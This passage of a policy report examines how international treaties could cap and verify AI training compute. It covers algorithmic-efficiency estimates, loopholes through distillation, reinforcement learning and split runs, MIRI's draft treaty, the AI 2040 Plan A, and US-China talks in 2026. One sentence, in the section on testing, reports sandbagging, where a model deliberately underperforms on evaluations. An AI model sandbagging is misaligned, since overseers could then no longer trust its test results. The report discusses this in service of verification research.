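*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher estimates. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of the data gives about 60-fold. The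 individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither figure is precise. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Two models from the Chinese Qwen family make the higher figures more plausible. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, scored better and took about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to the training compute needed falling about 40-fold a year. However, it writes much longer answers, so some of the compute saved in training goes into running it.

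One critic of the post argued that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks or may have seen some of the questions during training. The critic still forecast a 13-fold fall on the same index for the year to September 2026, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

A controlled experiment gave a far lower rate of improvement in efficiency, a factor of 1.57 a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the methods and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. But none of the runs used more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and the experiment left out synthetic data and everything developers do after pretraining.

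Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". Its writer, who worked on the 2024 estimate, accepts a criticism that the growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper found. The essay's best guess for all stages of training is still about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Planning around 10-fold is sensible, provided the treaty would also hold at 2-fold or 50-fold.

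### Catching up and going further

Catch-up progress lowers the compute needed to match an existing model's capability, while frontier progress raises the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Scher measured catch-up progress, but most earlier work tried to measure frontier progress. Catch-up is often faster because followers know the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on text the leading model generated.

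Negotiators therefore need to know whether the dangerous capability already exists. If it does, and the treaty is meant to stop it from spreading, the high catch-up rates apply. If no model has it yet and every country obeys the limit, developers have no stronger model to learn from. According to Epoch AI's essay, copying from a larger model reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability but doesn't take anyone beyond it. So a limit should last longer if states agree on it before the capability appears.

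Frontier models would still improve under a compute limit, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on its scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It estimates that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had been held constant, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. By this estimate, fixing training compute would have slowed progress by a little less than half.

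### How long a limit lasts

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes R times the limit today, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. It drops below the limit after

12 × ln R / ln g months.

If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the capability takes 10²⁶, R is 10. The table also shows the result for a capability that takes 100 times the limit.

| Source of the estimate | Fall in compute per year | Months until a capability at 10 times the limit falls below it | Months for one at 100 times the limit |
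|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57-fold | 61 | 123 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 25 | 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 | 24 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 | 20 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 | 13 |

If a capability initially needs ten times the compute limit, the compute it needs would fall below the limit after 40 months at the slow end of Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, or after 7 months at the fast end. Setting the limit ten times lower at the start would only double these times.

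Verification hardware takes longer than that to build. By the estimates Ansari cites, enough chips with guarantee processors would be in place in late 2031 at the earliest. If states had fixed a limit in April 2026 and efficiency tripled every year, models below the limit could by then match those that had originally needed about 400 times as much compute, even if the hardware counted compute more securely.

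### Reinforcement learning and distillation

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining. Later training, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular task, usually added about 1% to that compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. Other developers often did this later training repeatedly, so tracking it would have been tedious. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

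Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable, scoring 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A limit set between the two models' training compute would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

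Large training runs may still be useful. Epoch AI expects GPT-6 to use more compute again, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over. Transformer's older article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern, and a compute limit won't work if many other leading models do too.

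Counting all training compute would close part of the gap. A recital (explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act already includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total. In the worked example, pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Suppose the 100-billion-weight model then generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts at set tasks, and the operator trains it once on all of them. At 2 FLOP per weight per token for generation and 6 for training, this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold only if this additional compute is counted.

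A verifier would find this extra compute hard to confirm, because while the model writes its attempts, the chips do the same kind of work as when they serve users. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol for checking training data doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need only 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU threshold. It is uncertain whether today's models can be compressed with so little compute, but developers only have to train the teacher once.

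*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that this trick may not work in the EU, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by other indicators, such as benchmark results. A treaty based only on compute would have no second test. The treaty could count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, but the verifier would then have to know where the training text came from. Many teacher models already exist, and anyone can download the weights of some of them.

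### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute each time someone uses it. The model can reason for longer before answering, or write many answers and keep the best. Ansari notes that training thresholds don't capture this. *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as models with about ten times more training compute would have. A gain of that size would let a model trained with a tenth of the compute limit match one trained at the limit.

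*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that gains from extra inference threaten the whole approach of limiting compute, but also explains why those gains are bounded. Beyond a certain point, extra inference stops helping until researchers find better ways to use it. A model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. However, results in one series of tests improved over a 10,000-fold increase without levelling off, so the limit isn't fixed.

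Including inference in the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how people use a model after training. The paper suggests adding a second, lower training threshold as a partial solution. That would cover more of the models that can benefit from extra inference, but models below it would still not be covered.

A shortage of compute for inference may not hold back someone who wants to use a model for harm. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. Scher's critic replied that costs do matter for the most demanding tasks, which would most concern the parties to a treaty. A state could pay for even those tasks, so a treaty meant to restrict inference would have to limit how many chips each side may run, or also verify what the chips do after training.

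### Adding up split and successive runs

Suppose an operator trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, saves the weights, and later trains them with another 9 × 10²⁴. Each run stays below a limit of 10²⁵, but together they use nearly twice that. The operator could also keep each cluster below the limit by splitting one run between two clusters, which is already practical. A web page titled *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train that model on several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

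A compute limit has to cover all the training that produced a model's weights, which a count taken at each cluster can't establish alone. For each run, the operator would have to show either that the weights started out random or which earlier run produced them, and the verifier would add up the compute used across the whole chain of runs. A training transcript already contains the starting weights, so this could work for declared models if proofs of provenance become reliable.

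Published weights make it harder to write a rule for counting training compute. If every model inherits the compute of the weights it started from, a student who slightly adjusts a downloaded model on a laptop could break a treaty. If downloaded weights count as zero, a state can build on the best open model without counting the compute used to train it. Negotiators could count inherited compute only when the new training exceeds some minimum, but operators could then split their training into many rounds, each just below that minimum.

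### Would a limit slow the algorithms too?

A compute limit might also slow the research that makes it less effective. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed several well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

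Two larger changes became more valuable as models grew. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers that language models use today. The other was a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

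If most progress works like this, developers need more and more compute to benefit from new algorithms and to find out which ones work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Their evidence is thin, though, because they experimented on models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger.

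A limit also wouldn't take away efficiency gains that developers have already made. A transformer trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be just as efficient under a treaty. Models can also improve without extra compute. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Both are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the difference.

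Research uses a lot of compute outside final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A limit on the size of each run would not restrict most of these experiments, since they can be much smaller than a full training run. A limit on each developer's total compute would restrict the experiments, but verifying it would require a kind of compute accounting that nobody has yet demonstrated.

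Even a limit on total compute might do little to stop improvements in data, because researchers can test a new way of filtering text in a small run. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more to progress than better model designs, at least in small models. They also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could run small data tests themselves, which might speed up progress a lot. A limit would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, but treaty designers shouldn't count on it stopping.

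### Lowering the threshold

States could keep pace with better algorithms by lowering the limit every year. This would bring smaller and more ordinary computers under the treaty. The table starts from a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 9,800 H100s can reach in 30 days at 40% utilisation, and lowers it for three years at each of the main rates:

| Yearly reduction | Limit after three years (FLOP) | Hardware that reaches it in 30 days |
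|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 360 H100s |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 45 H100s |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2 or 3 H100s |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | One H100, in about 32 hours |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. Scher's rates come from only two years of data and partly reflect distillation, and work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that efficiency gains shrink in smaller runs. But even the first row's limit of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the compute used for GPT-3, would be harder to enforce. By Shavit's figures, catching a run of that size takes about 30 times as many inspections as catching one of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A site with 360 H100s would also be easy to mistake for an ordinary commercial building.

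States would also have to agree on each reduction, even though estimates of progress differ widely. They could instead limit "effective compute", which multiplies the actual compute by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better indicator of risk than actual compute, but much harder to measure. The verifier would need to know how efficient the operator's algorithms are, which is one of the secrets an operator most wants to protect.

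Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, and a risk index that combines several measures. The threshold could work as a filter, because it always selects the year's most unusual models for testing, but it can't serve as a fixed ceiling, since it would rise whenever everyone trained larger models.

An outdated threshold does less damage when it is used only as a filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If crossing the threshold only means that a developer has to register a model, setting it too low mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. A treaty could use a low threshold in the same way and base any further requirements on tests of the model's capabilities.

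The number of models to test would grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler mention the burden of testing, and evidence that the models covered are harmless, as reasons to raise a threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If a treaty uses compute to select which models to test, its parties can weigh these reasons and adjust the threshold as testing improves, but verifiers then need to know that the model they test is the one the cluster trained.

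## Treaty rules and the checks each one needs

Besides limiting compute, states could agree to ban training altogether, allow only approved models to run, require developers to declare large runs and submit the models for testing, or ban particular methods and data. Verifying each rule requires checking a different combination of the operator's claims about amount, kind of work, provenance, completeness and capability.

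| Rule | Claims to verify | Possible methods | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run stays below a compute cap | Amount, completeness, and provenance if the run builds on earlier weights | Chip counts, compute accounting, records of the starting weights | What the model can do |
| No training, but inference is allowed | Kind of work, completeness | Power meters, telemetry, network taps | What happens to the text that models write |
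| Only approved models may run | Provenance of the replies, completeness | Proofs of inference, exact replay, attestation | What users do with the replies |
| Developers declare large runs and submit the models for testing | Amount, provenance, completeness, capability | Compute accounting, transcripts, tests of the model | Abilities that the tests miss |
| Certain methods or data are banned | Provenance, completeness | Transcripts, recomputation, proofs of training | Small amounts of banned data, and research outside large runs |

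All five rules need a completeness check, because an operator could otherwise obey a rule in its declared work and break it in undeclared work, such as training on a hidden cluster.

A ban on training requires the operator to reveal the least, since the verifier doesn't need to know which model is running or what data went into it. The ban is weakest against reinforcement learning, because generating a model's attempts at set tasks is ordinary inference. The operator could generate the attempts legally at a declared site and train on them at a hidden one. In the earlier example with 2 trillion tokens of attempts, this would move a quarter of the arithmetic to the declared site.

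A rule allowing only approved models is the closest to being checkable with current tools. The treaty body would keep a hash of each approved model's weights, and the operator would prove that randomly chosen replies came from one of those models. FlashProve takes 72 times as much computing as ordinary processing, so proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the operator's computing. At that rate, if the operator secretly used another model for 1% of replies, the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting it after about 300,000 replies. However, the operator would have to serve the whole-number version of the model, and every update would need a new approval.

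When a treaty requires testing, a transcript links the model being tested to the one the cluster trained, but it doesn't improve the tests themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led from Oxford, lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, among the open-ended challenges of evaluation.

### Why transcripts don't repair a loosening cap

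Suppose a treaty caps each run at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. Three years after the treaty begins, the operator in the worked example trains another model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This model is as capable as one that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The operator hands over a complete transcript, and the verifier replays every step and finds no discrepancy.

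An efficient training run that stays below the compute cap complies with the rule, however dangerous the model may be, and a verified transcript will prove that it complied. Better verification can't solve this problem, because the operator hasn't hidden anything. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, likewise separates algorithmic efficiency from hidden clusters and split runs, since efficiency changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

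Transcripts are valuable because they make other rules checkable. A transcript shows whether the operator used a banned training method and, if the treaty requires testing, that the testers have the right model. Combined with test results, transcripts would also show how much compute each capability now takes. The parties need to know this to lower a cap in time, but operators would be reluctant to reveal it.

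### A draft agreement with two thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 combines a cap with other rules for this reason. Under the treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task. The agreement could last for decades.

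The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. Training the 100-billion-weight model in the worked example would take nine times the Strict Threshold. The draft's estimates are about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, so new runs on that scale would also be banned, though people could keep using the existing models.

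With thresholds this low, the verifier must account for nearly all of a cluster's capacity. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in less than three days. If the verifier could account for 95% of that capacity, the remaining 5% could still reach 10²² FLOP in 14 hours and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At the same utilisation, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days but need five years to reach 10²⁴. The rule therefore does little to enforce the lower threshold, but a single group of this size can't realistically exceed the upper one. About 61 such groups working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if training across many sites loses little efficiency, which the Oxford report assumes as a deliberately pessimistic case.

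Scher and colleagues accept the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the Strict Threshold in a little over four years. A single discovery could shorten this, since the switch to transformers saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research that would improve AI algorithms or undermine the verification.

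Scher and colleagues would check the research restrictions mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two compute thresholds use only approved methods, for example from a list. A training transcript, which is less useful for checking a compute cap, could reveal a new algorithm in such a run. That would be evidence of forbidden research even if the run used a tenth of the permitted compute.

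It wouldn't cover small experiments such as Patel and Han's, whose largest runs used a thousandth of the lower threshold. Similar research would leave no record for inspectors to check.

The draft agreement also has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that controls on training wouldn't be enough once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, and that controlling inference would need more invasive checks. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but say the political will doesn't exist.

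### Plan A and a moving ceiling

"Plan A" comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters released in July 2026. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, agree on where all existing chips are, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that the world would first pause new training, probably with a check that clusters are doing only inference. Training would resume in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time.

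Plan A starts with a ban on training and later limits what models can do. A capability limit avoids the main weakness of a compute cap, which allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Enforcing a capability limit requires reliable capability tests and evidence that the operator has no stronger model than the ones it submits.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Ansari cites much longer estimates for new chips, so this timeline may be realistic only for devices that inspectors add to existing data centres. Those devices still need work, and in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo asks engineers to build and test verification devices, including kits that would restrict existing hardware to inference.

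The scenario's team expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. If that share applied worldwide, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted would stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a million, more than three times as many. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that a hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That estimate is fragile, and *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

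Plan A also differs from the draft treaty in its approach to research, which it would make public while slowing algorithmic progress. One commenter on the announcement objected that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict publication and have American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and each could run it without the other noticing. One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither side has a way to verify that an idea hasn't spread, so better monitoring of chips is unlikely to settle this dispute.

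Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 scenario assumes the political change it would need to bring about. He says its writers individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and put the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously damaged within ten years at about 48%.

### An agreement that only gives warning

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it, but could make the run as large as they liked. Each side would get some warning of what the other was building.

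In this design, laboratories, cloud companies and cluster operators would have to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare selected records with lists of chips and results from other monitoring. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could request managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield unrelated secrets.

A reporting agreement requires evidence of how much compute was used and whether the reports are complete, but not of the data or methods. Improvements in algorithms also weaken it less than they weaken a cap. More of the runs that matter would fall below the threshold, but the agreement would not classify those runs as safe. The parties could lower the threshold without forbidding anything that developers already do, although more operators would have to report.

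The leading country is more likely to sign if it expects to gain little from surprise. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both sides believe a small lead won't last. A country that expects a lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and no verification method can change that.

### What each check gives away

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to find out could also spy. The talks failed, as Daley recounts, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

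AI verification involves the same conflict between assurance and secrecy. Each method gives the verifier different opportunities to learn things the treaty doesn't require it to know:

| Method | What the operator risks revealing | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and recomputation | Data, code and weights, to whoever runs the check | A sealed room that releases only the result |
| Cryptographic proofs | The size of the run, and in some systems the model's architecture | Proofs that hide the architecture too |
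| Attestation | The training program, if the verifier has to read it before approving it | Review of the code on a neutral machine |
| Power meters and telemetry | When the cluster is busy, how long each step takes, and when machines fail | A device that reports only alarms |
| Compute accounting and network taps | The timing and size of every job, including military ones | Hashes in place of the traffic, and totals in place of single jobs |
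| Physical inspection | The layout, equipment and weak points of the site | Managed access |

Daley requires such safeguards to be "filterable". The verifier should be able to learn only whether the operator complied, and the operator should be able to check what the verifier collected and kept. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for something similar by separating the capture of evidence from its evaluation.

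Hiding the contents of reports isn't always enough, because a series of seemingly harmless reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. An intelligence agency could combine the reports with satellite images, hiring and publications, and analyse stored reports again years later with better AI. Daley's main argument is that improvements can work against each other, because the software that makes a violation easier to find also makes secrets easier to infer.

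Completeness conflicts most sharply with secrecy, because the operator has to account for every job, including any run for the army or the intelligence services. Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large clusters between the two, because satellites can photograph the buildings but can't show what the work inside is for.

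Exempting military clusters would give each side a legal place to hide a forbidden run. The Oxford report instead assumes that future treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses, and looks for verification methods that would still protect secrets. It also recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would help inspectors reach the infrastructure without learning about those sites.

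The Oxford report is optimistic about verifying rules on data-centre computations, provided there are five years of serious effort, but it expects verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. IFP is confident that hardware could verify complex claims about AI without exposing sensitive information. Daley is more cautious, calling it conjecture that filterability would work against a state. Daley's caution seems the better basis for a treaty because nobody has tested a complete system against a state's specialists, but it is also a reason to start building and attacking prototypes.

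### Can inspectors stand in for missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but they argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. With enough political will, they think, states could have strong verification before all the technology is ready. The institute's draft treaty follows this approach by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips.

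The argument works well for claims about physical things. Inspectors can count chips, follow cables, attach their own power meters and confirm that unused machines are off. They can also witness the reference recordings that a signature check needs. To help enforce a ban on large training runs, they could remove the fast connections between groups of chips, and each group could still serve users. Removing these connections would hinder training less if developers learn to train efficiently over slow ones.

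Physical access helps less with checking the provenance of training data, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training on banned or permitted data. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the data and code or rerun part of the training. A regulator can demand this from a company in its own country, but a rival state making the same demand would be asking for the secrets that cryptographic proofs and sealed rooms are meant to protect.

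Physical access can therefore replace immature technology for counting compute and, to a large extent, for stopping large-scale training. For rules about data and methods, it mostly replaces the technical problem with the political problem of getting governments to agree to the access. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, even though inspectors would have visited only a handful of sites a year. Continuous access to every large data centre would be a much larger concession, and is probably realistic only if the governments involved come to fear unrestrained AI more than espionage.

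### From an alarm to a decision

After an alarm, preserving evidence is urgent. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, so the operator could complete it and erase the traces before diplomats have arranged a visit. The treaty should require the operator to keep all its snapshots and logs from the period in question and commit to them within hours.

The operator should then have a chance to explain the alarm. The verifier can compare the explanation with a source that doesn't share the weakness of the one that raised the alarm, such as network records if the alarm came from a power meter. The two sides can also recompute a sample of the declared work from the hours around the alarm. If the results match but the declared work doesn't account for the power the chips drew, undeclared work becomes more likely.

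If doubts remain, the next step is managed access to the chips and the staff. A treaty needs a deadline for each step, and should treat a refusal to preserve records or admit inspectors as a breach in itself. Otherwise an operator could delay indefinitely while claiming to comply.

The parties also have to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, as in Daley's design. The draft treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows states to go further to disrupt the development of superintelligence. Such serious measures need much stronger evidence than an alarm. Officials will still have to decide under uncertainty, and Daley warns that a treaty's domestic opponents can use that uncertainty to demand increasingly intrusive checks.

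### Where governments and laboratories stood in November 2026

IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing that research with a rival would require a way to verify what each side's clusters do. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) named computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification.

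Leading American companies have also signed an accord with the White House, but it is voluntary and gives a Chinese verifier no right to check anything.

In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

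On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his government's aims for the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Both would be useful, but neither involves checking what the other country has trained.

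Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026), from a Russian state news organisation, quoted Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed on precautions. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

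Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* noted after the meeting that the White House had not yet released its own account. Without a published text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the guardrails include a rule that a verifier could check. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

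Three days before the summit, the US government had tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. To enforce these rules, the United States must know where chips go. A treaty would need the same information, but the United States is collecting it to hold China back.

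In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the incident channel would first require both governments to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The channel would at least give each government somewhere to ask for an explanation, but a company can report an incident without letting anyone inspect its training runs.
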